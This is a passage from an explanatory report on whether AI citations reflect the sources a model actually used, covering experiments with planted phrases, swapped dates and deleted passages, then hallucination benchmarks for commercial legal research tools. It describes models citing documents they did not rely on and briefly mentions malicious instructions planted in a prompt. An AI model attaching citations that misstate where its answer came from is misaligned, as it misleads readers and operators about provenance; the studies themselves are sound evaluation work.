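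The last two columns of the table are the researchers' control for this problem. They gave the model only the altered document and checked whether it still produced the phrase. It did so in 14% to 21% of cases, and they concluded that most altered documents did not contain the claim. But the model produced the phrase from the documents it had originally cited in only 30% to 41% of cases, so its failure to produce the phrase is weak evidence that a document lacks the claim. Among the relevant documents, the model produced the phrase about half as often from the altered ones as from the originals. If half of the altered ones supported the claim, the rate of unsupported citations would fall from 57% to about 28%. The rate could also be higher than 28%, since the model may have produced some phrases from memory. A run with no documents would have shown how often that happens.

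The experiment shows that copied words can lead the model to cite a document. The random documents are the clearest evidence, because Nixon's speech is plainly unrelated to *Rocky*.

### The same test with one citation per sentence

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one. In one case, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then cited the cartoon for Ledger's role in *The Dark Knight*, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

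On the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, the citations for 14.0% of claims moved with the phrase to a relevant but uncited passage, and 10.8% moved with it to a random one. Relevance mattered far less than for Command-R+. On three other question sets, the rates for relevant passages were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model cites when no phrase is planted. For relevant but uncited passages, the citation rate is zero by construction, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt. The check matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its answer, but it had cited all of them beforehand, so this rate doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When only citations attached to the right claim are counted, the rate is 11% to 20%.

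They describe their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That figure has the same problem as the 57%, because it measures how easily a planted phrase moves a citation. They also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage did contain the words. They haven't checked by hand how often that reading fits.

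The test is still useful for comparing models. Khan and Bhuyan ran it on three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None of the agents resisted planted phrases measurably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one question set. This is unsurprising, as the training did not reward citing the right passage. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points or more.

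### Changing the fact

A more direct test is to change the retrieved passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false value, and answered from memory if it repeats the original. They discarded answers that fitted neither pattern.

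For example, they changed the dates in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model still answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model accepted the date and cited the passages for it, so its citations were faithful even though the answer was wrong.

Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, so the model family matters as well. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation.

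The rate depends heavily on how implausible the false date is:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is good judgment, so the smallest change to the date gives the fairest estimate. Even that estimate measures the model's resistance to contradiction. Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the false date while warning that the source looked wrong, and Abbas and colleagues counted those answers as coming from the passages.

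The first attempt gave much higher rates because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its body, so a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Fixing the titles and dropping questions that contained the original value cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A deeper limitation is that the substitution test creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory that ordinary retrieval usually doesn't have. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any documents, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. When unaltered passages agree with the model's memory, either could have produced the answer. The test shows which one prevails when they disagree, which may not be the one that produced the original claim.

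Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers couldn't tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the support check. That argument is sound for ordinary retrieval, but it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the true value from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the value it gave. The classifier missed the conflict between the date in the claim and the date in the passage. A better support judge would have caught all 35, though it would still accept both kinds of citation when the documents agree with the model's memory.

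### Removing documents

If a model drew a claim from a document, removing the document should make the model less likely to make that claim. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) removed, replaced or duplicated one retrieved passage at a time, on questions that needed facts from more than one article. Where possible, the passage was one that the model reported using and that the benchmark listed as necessary.

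| Change to the passage | Correct answers, Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Replaced with a related passage that lacks the fact | 27.0% | 49% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

So the models depended on these passages for many of their answers. With no passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% correctly, which suggests that many of the answers that stayed correct after a removal came from memory. However, the experiment measured the effect on whole answers and did not test individual inline citations.

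Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a finer method that scores every sentence in the prompt. They call its result "contributive" attribution, meaning the sources that caused a statement, as opposed to "corroborative" attribution, meaning the sources that support it. The method deletes a random half or so of the sentences, computes the probability p that the model would still write the same statement, and repeats this with other random deletions. It then fits a simple equation:

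log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in the prompt and 0 if the method deleted it. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. That still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

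Deletion works badly when several documents contain the same fact. Suppose the model writes a statement with 95% probability if at least one copy of the fact remains, and with 5% probability if none does. The log-odds on the left of the equation then differ by 5.9, which is the score of a single copy. With two copies, deleting one matters only if the other is also gone, which happens half the time, so each scores about 2.9. With n copies, each scores 5.9 / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is only 0.37 when there are five. A random deletion removes all five copies one time in 32, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random deletions removes them all. Removing one document at a time is even worse, because every copy scores zero when there are two or more.

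A model may still produce a claim from memory after the document supporting it is removed. A low score can therefore mean that the model needed none of the documents or that any one of several would have been enough. This probably explains why ContextCite did no better than chance (AUC 0.51) when Abbas and colleagues tested it on claims from Qwen2.5-7B.

Jain and Vedam saw the effect of repeated evidence directly. In seven of the 51 questions for which the system had retrieved two necessary passages (13.7%), removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. For one of these questions, the model could identify a series of novels from either of two articles, but named a different series when it had neither.

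Deletion can also miss a document's influence on a sentence when that influence comes through an earlier sentence of the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", it can calculate the age from the first sentence. Deleting the document with the birth date then has little measured effect on the second sentence, even though the age depends on that document.

### Looking inside the network

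Researchers might not need to infer reliance from changed answers if they could follow the model's computation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

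The decision to cite depended strongly on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried a signal from there to "Uganda" in the question. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no single component could restore most of it. Turning a group of components up by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and turning a group down by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones.

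The values at the answer word were not among the most important, which van Dort and Heuss interpret as a sign that citing can run in parallel with answering. That would make post-rationalization easy. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Their unrelated documents differed in both the name and the fact. A document about Uganda's lakes would have been a better test of whether a matching name is enough. The study covers only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

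Other evidence from inside models suggests that a model can draw on the documents and its stored knowledge together. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured activity in the attention layers, which draw on the documents, and in the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge. In two Llama models, feed-forward activity was stronger for correct citations than for incorrect ones. The models may be using their knowledge to recognize a good source. Dassen and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the statement, so their detector predicts support and cannot identify post-rationalization.

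Abbas and colleagues tried a signal that takes less computation, comparing the model's predictions for a value with and without the documents. Its average AUC was 0.79 when they told the detector which value to examine. Even so, at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The comparison shows whether the model knew the fact, but models often follow the document even when they already know the fact.

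### Citing while writing or afterwards

Wallat and colleagues regard citations as unfaithful by design when a separate search adds them after the answer is finished, because the search plays no part in writing the answer. It can return a document the model used, but only by chance. A model that cites while writing may rely on the source it cites, but this isn't guaranteed. The model writes from left to right, so when it puts a marker after a claim, it has already written the claim. Command-R+ even drafts the whole answer before it adds any markers.

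A system can also try to identify which sources the model used after the answer is written. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's attention or other internal values. ContextCite also works on finished answers. When the system adds a citation therefore matters less than whether it chooses the citation by comparing texts or by testing a source's influence on the answer.

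Adding citations afterwards can still give better support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards, nearly all using the same Llama model. Human reviewers found full support in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. On the ALCE benchmark, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, and its counterpart for citing during writing found 37%.

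Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. On a claim-verification dataset, citing during writing had an F1 of 94% but found only 27% of the reference citations, even though an F1 that high should require a recall of at least 89%. The general result also contrasts with the earlier ALCE experiment, in which ChatGPT's scores fell sharply when it answered from memory and software then looked for passages to cite. How well citing after writing works depends heavily on whether the citation step can search again and check what it finds. None of these scores measures whether the model relied on the sources it cited, so a method could score highest with citations that had no influence on the answer.

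### What reliance matters for

Whether the model relied on a source matters little to a reader who opens it and finds that it supports the claim. The document is equally good evidence whether the model read it before or after settling on an answer. People often look up a reference for something they already know, and nobody objects if the reference is sound. A reliable document about Berlin confirms the answer even if the model did not use it, although Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage which did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power".

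Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system could name "model memory" as its source when it answers from memory. That would be more honest about where the claim came from, but if it replaced a link to a supporting document, the reader would have nothing to check.

Reliance matters more to readers who don't check the source, if they take a citation as a sign that the answer came from a trusted one. It also matters to operators, who need to know that correcting a document will change the answers. When they investigate a mistake, they need to find the text that caused it, which may not support the answer. ContextCite can help find such text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a prompt, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

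Even a careful reader has some reason to care whether the model used the source it cites, because a model that already has an answer may cite the one document that supports it and leave out others that don't. In the invented Westmark example, a model that learned the old eviction rule in training could cite *Dunn* for it without using the decision that overruled *Dunn*, even though that decision was in the same prompt.

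## Hallucination benchmarks for legal research tools

Companies promote AI legal research tools by pointing to their citations. Several groups have tested these tools by grading their answers to legal questions, and they often report a "hallucination rate". In these tests, "hallucination" covers far more than invented cases, so a rate is hard to interpret without the grading rules.

The usual baseline is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), which tested general-purpose models without retrieval. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, the researchers asked 2023 models more than 800,000 questions with verifiable answers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%. Magesh and colleagues, whose team included Dahl, put the highest rate at 82%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on details of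 district court cases. How confident they sounded was unrelated to whether they were right.

Dahl and colleagues could check answers against a database of known facts. Legal research tools are harder to grade because they write several paragraphs with citations, and someone has to read the cited cases to see whether they support the text.

### The Stanford study

By early 2024, vendors were advertising RAG as the solution to hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said that it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw service, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested three products that spring. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers.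 The researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

They prepared 202 questions in four groups:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Can a private party sue under a section of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
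| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Twenty questions came from bar exam practice material and 20 from LegalBench, an existing set of legal tasks. The researchers wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the full list publicly before running it, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones made the tools fail. The exception was a question about abortion law that they had already tried.

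The researchers pasted each question into the commercial tools by hand, starting a new conversation each time. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May. They also instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This probably led it to answer some questions it would otherwise have declined, so its error rate might have been lower with a more cautious prompt.

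### How the graders coded an answer

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement, even an immaterial one, made an answer incorrect. An incomplete answer counted as correct if everything in it was true and relevant. Irrelevant answers counted as refusals.

The graders then judged the citations in correct answers only. An answer was "grounded" if every important legal proposition had an applicable source, and "ungrounded" if at least one had no citation. It was "misgrounded" if a cited source didn't support the proposition or didn't apply, for instance because it came from the wrong jurisdiction. The graders labeled an answer with both faults "misgrounded", the more serious of the two.

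The study illustrates the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Labels | Final category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
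| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

Under these rules, a tool that links only to real cases can still have a very high hallucination rate. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a tool that cites *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. All its links would work, but nearly all its correct answers would be misgrounded. The invented Westmark answer about withholding rent would have the same problem without the sentence citing *Harlow*, the made-up case. The two remaining citations lead to real decisions, but both statements of law are wrong.

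LexisNexis promised only that the linked documents were real. Even that may not always have been true, since Magesh and colleagues mention a law professor who reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

Graders checked correctness first and didn't judge the citations in incorrect answers, so a misattribution that made an answer wrong was recorded only as "incorrect". "Misgrounded" covers answers that state the law correctly but cite the wrong source for it. The headline rate adds the two categories together, so it doesn't measure how often the tools misattributed a claim.

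To test these rules, a fourth evaluator regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions, which produced the kappa of 0.77 mentioned earlier. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 72% to 94%. Even at 72%, such disagreements are unlikely to make one tool's error rate look twice as high as another's.

### Results by tool

The study lists the number of failures for each type of question, from which the following rates can be calculated:

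| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was kept down because it did not fully answer most questions. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded about as often as GPT-4's. Benchmarks should therefore report accuracy rates alongside hallucination rates.

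The difference in hallucination rate between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is too large to be due to chance. With 202 questions, the 95% interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw.

| Hallucination rate by group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
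| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Retrieval seems to have helped most with factual recall, where GPT-4 was wrong more than half the time. But some of the improvement comes from giving fewer complete answers. Of the 30 factual recall questions, Westlaw's tool failed to answer 23 completely and Lexis+ AI failed to answer 14 completely. The low hallucination rates on false-premise questions are also partly due to the scoring rules, which counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as a correct reply.

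Some answers were impressive. One question was whether a six-year time limit applied to certain whistleblower retaliation claims. The Supreme Court had once found the statute ambiguous, and Congress had since amended it. Lexis+ AI identified the question as out of date and cited the current section.

### A holding reversed and an argument credited to the court

Westlaw's tool generated the claim that when a lender receives the collateral behind a fraudulent loan, part of the loan money has been returned. It cited *Robers v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. The Court read the statute's phrase about property "returned" as referring to the money the banks had lost, not the collateral.

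A database lookup would find *Robers* at the cited page under the correct name. A measure of textual similarity would probably score the citation highly, because the opinion discusses collateral, returned property and the words "any part". Only a reader who understands how the Court interpreted that phrase will notice that the answer states the opposite. Yet the study classifies this clear misattribution as an "incorrect" answer and does not grade the citation itself.

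Appeal decisions describe the lower court's ruling before overturning it, so a model that relies on the wrong few paragraphs will report the overturned ruling as the law. When asked about restrictive covenants, Westlaw's tool reported that *Doo v. Packwood* had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable. That was the trial court's finding, and the appeal court reversed it. The tool made the same mistake with *Chizmar v. Mackie*, an Alaskan case about emotional harm from a misdiagnosis.

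In another answer, the tool said that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized that 18 U.S.C. § 3583, the federal statute on supervised release after prison, was unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, but the Tenth Circuit disagreed. The opinion also discussed an earlier Supreme Court ruling that one application of one subsection was unconstitutional. The tool seems to have both attributed the defendant's position to the court and extended the Supreme Court's narrow ruling to the whole section.

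### Where the errors came from

Each commercial tool lists the documents it retrieved. By comparing those lists with the answers, the researchers assigned one or more likely causes to each hallucination:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
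| Agreeing with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the tool missed the most relevant sources. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but a lawyer would have recognized before searching that the question was about negligence.

An inapplicable authority is a source from the wrong court, jurisdiction, statute or period. For example, when asked about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that every legal benchmark should account for applicability, because a real case supports a proposition only for a particular jurisdiction, date and court. An ordinary support judge would miss the error if the cited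 passage matched the sentence's claim.

Reasoning errors are failures to understand a source the tool did find, as in the Second Life example. Multiplying each error type's share by the tool's number of hallucinations gives the approximate number of answers with that error. Westlaw's tool had about 13 answers with poor retrieval and Lexis+ AI had about 16. For inapplicable authority, the numbers were about 15 and 13. But Westlaw's tool had about 40 answers with reasoning errors and Lexis+ AI had only about 10, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in hallucinations between the two tools.

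These causes are partly guesswork, because the researchers couldn't see which excerpts each tool had passed to its language model. An apparent misreading may have been an accurate reading of an excerpt that was missing a crucial sentence.

The tools rarely accepted a false premise, but their answers could be odd when they did. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes a test outside the benchmark in which a user asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright.

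### The vendors' objections

The first objection was that the study had tested the wrong product. When it appeared in May 2024, the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for searching primary law, and that the Westlaw product was the right tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw product.

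The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that product three times. The company let them test it after the first version of the study came out. The product gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated twice as often.

Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the Westlaw tool, showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the Stanford questions included types the company rarely or never saw from customers.

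Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions aren't a representative sample of what customers ask, which only the vendors know. They chose difficult questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research and because vendors had claimed to avoid hallucinations altogether.

Their results can still be used to test Dahn's explanation. Westlaw's hallucination rate was at least 25% on each of the five types of question in the general research group, so no mix of those types would bring it down to 10%. The rate was highest, at 45%, on 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors. The mix matters much more for Lexis+ AI, which made no errors on the well-established rules but failed on 40% of questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another.

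A difference in grading could explain more of the gap. Under the Stanford rules, an answer fails if it contains one false sentence or one bad citation. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) separates wrong references in correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are entirely wrong. If the internal tests counted only entirely wrong answers as failures, 90% and 42% could both be right. Nobody outside the company can check, because it hasn't published the questions or the grades.

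In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis presented the results as a success and repeated that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". It also said that no generative AI tool could be completely accurate.

### How harmful a wrong citation is

Dahn argues that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because a researcher who opens the cited case will notice the error. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because looking up an invented case exposes it, while finding a wrong reference takes careful reading. Both are right about different readers, since a lawyer who reads every cited case loses some time, but one who trusts the link may file a false statement with a court.

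Dahn concedes that even if errors fell to 1%, lawyers would still have to check every answer, because they wouldn't know which ones were wrong. Customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024. At the company's own accuracy rate, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

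### Long answers and the rate per claim

Westlaw's tool produced the longest answers, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 25%. Westlaw's rate was 33%, so length could explain about half of the difference.

A rate per claim avoids the problem. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, report both measures for eight systems built for research, using questions about the EU's data protection law (in English) and a national civil code (in French). Two of their systems look almost the same when judged by answer on the English questions:

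| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral, an older open model, with search by meaning | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

A claim from the Mixtral system was three times as likely to lack support as one from GPT-5, but GPT-5 made three times as many claims. Which system is better depends on whether the reader needs the extra detail. A reader who wants one rule will read only a few claims and is less likely to encounter an unsupported one with GPT-5, while a reader who copies the whole answer into a memo takes about the same risk with either system.

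Das and colleagues also separately count claims that the evidence contradicts, but those figures are doubtful. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the French questions, they report contradicted claims in 16.6% of answers, but unsupported or contradicted claims in 8.3%. The second figure can't be smaller than the first, because it should include every answer with a contradicted claim.

Their results on false premises differ from Stanford's. In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, the questions with false premises produced high hallucination rates. Stanford's lenient rule for "I cannot find any information" may explain part of the difference, and the studies also tested different systems.

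### The Vals report on newer tools

The Stanford rates are for products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the tests, followed by an assistant called Protégé in January 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) says Westlaw's current CoCounsel dates from August 2025 and therefore advises reading the Stanford study with caution.

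Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, ran the best-known later comparison, *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it asked ChatGPT with web search and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions written by large US law firms, and later discarded one because of an error. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

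| | Legal AI tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% to 81% | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness (citations) | 76% on average | 70% | Below all the AI tools |

The accuracy score for lawyers and the citation scores come from LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). On these figures, legal databases made little difference to accuracy but some to citations.

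Graders gave each answer up to 3 points, with 2 for an answer that reached the right conclusion but contained small errors or omissions. A tool scores 80% if four in five answers get full marks and the rest get nothing, or if two in five get full marks and the rest get 2 points. In the second case, three in five answers are flawed. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors, although LLRX reads it that way. The score also can't be compared with Stanford's accuracy rates.

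Vals AI does score citations separately, on this scale:

| Points | What the citations are like |
|---|---|
| 3 | They include the expected sources, with at most minor errors of form |
| 2 | They are relevant but weaker, such as a lower court's ruling or a law that has since changed |
| 1 | They include some expected sources, but another citation doesn't support the answer or a statement has none |
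| 0 | There are none, or they neither match the expected sources nor support the answer |

This score combines whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is still valid law, and whether it is the best source. An answer that scores 1 may contain an invented case, a misread case or a sentence without a citation. An answer that scores 2 may cite outdated law or a sound ruling from a lower court. The legal tools' six-point advantage could come from any of these, so it doesn't show that they misattribute less often.

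The test was also easier than real research because each question came with an instruction about where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vendors could withdraw before publication, which would tend to remove weak results. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew its tool, Vincent AI, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant was its customer.

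The tools still made mistakes that lawyers didn't. One question asked whether California law gave certain remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers saw that it concerned securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some took it for a real estate question and others missed the right provisions. The lawyers did worse than the tools where they wrote too little. On whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofits, they scored 18% for a short answer that left out the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% or more.

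### When the right case is missing

When a research tool fails to find the right case, it should report that it found nothing suitable. Demir tested how often models do this using CaseHOLD, a set of passages in which US courts cite other cases. Each passage omits the court's description of the cited case's holding, and the model has to choose it from five similar descriptions. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case and added the option "none of the listed holdings".

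Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, most often. When the right holding was present, all six chose "none" less than 8% of the time, so they were strongly biased toward giving an answer. Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, and most were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so stronger ones may do better.

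The test has no retrieval step and requires the model to choose from a list, so its error rates don't carry over to commercial tools. But it isolates one likely cause of inapplicable citations. A system that always picks the closest match will cite an unsuitable case whenever its search misses the suitable one.

### Evidence from courts and controlled trials

Court cases show that newer products can still contribute to false citations, though they give no error rate. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit criticized a lawyer for a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the brief contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments but cited real authorities, so a check for non-existent cases would have found nothing wrong with those authorities. Demir describes a second federal case, from October 2026,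 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted to copying legal propositions from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

Controlled trials measure the work that people produce with a tool, including any corrections they make to its output. LLRX describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, which relies on retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive.

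The result for Vincent AI is encouraging, but it may be because the tool made few errors or because the students caught them. Lawyers in a hurry would benefit from a tool that makes few errors, but they might not catch the errors that the students did.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarizes several trials of other legal work. In one, 59 law students used GPT-4 for drafting and worked much faster, with little or no change in quality. In another, with 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting of the original text cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. If the same holds for legal research, a tool that marks the relevant passage in a cited case would help a lawyer more than one that only describes the case.

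## How citators track whether a case is still good law

US lawyers use a citator to find out whether a later court has overruled a case, as happened to *Dunn* in the invented Westmark example. The best-known citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Lawyers treat the flags these services put on cases as nearly authoritative, but the services often disagree about how later courts treated a case.

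### How a case loses authority

In the United States and other common-law countries, judges decide new cases partly by following earlier ones, called precedents. Whether a judge has to follow a precedent depends on which court set it. Kirschenfeld explains in *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016) that precedents from a state's own courts can bind its judges, while those from other states can only persuade them. Federal trial courts follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region, or circuit. A decision of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, therefore binds a federal trial judge in Atlanta but not one in Boston.

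Lawyers call a decision "good law" while it keeps its authority. It can lose that authority when the losing side appeals and a higher court reverses it. A court can also overrule a decision in a later, separate case, as the US Supreme Court did to *Casey* in 2022. A legislature can abrogate a decision by passing a statute that changes the rule, even if the statute doesn't mention the decision.

Any of these events may affect only part of a case. Suppose *Dunn* held that a landlord cannot evict a tenant who withholds rent, and that an email counts as written notice of a defect. If Westmark's supreme court overruled only the eviction rule in 2019, lawyers could still cite *Dunn* for the email rule.

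It isn't always obvious that a case has lost its authority. In *Brandenburger v. Thompson* (1974), the Ninth Circuit accepted an exception meant to encourage private lawsuits that enforce important public policies. The Supreme Court later rejected that exception in *Alyeska Pipeline*. A federal trial court in Ohio then listed *Brandenburger* among several decisions that had recognized the exception. Kirschenfeld describes these decisions as implicitly overruled. A citator has to record correctly that the Ohio court was reporting the Supreme Court's rejection of the exception, not expressing its own disagreement with *Brandenburger*.

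### How a citator entry is made

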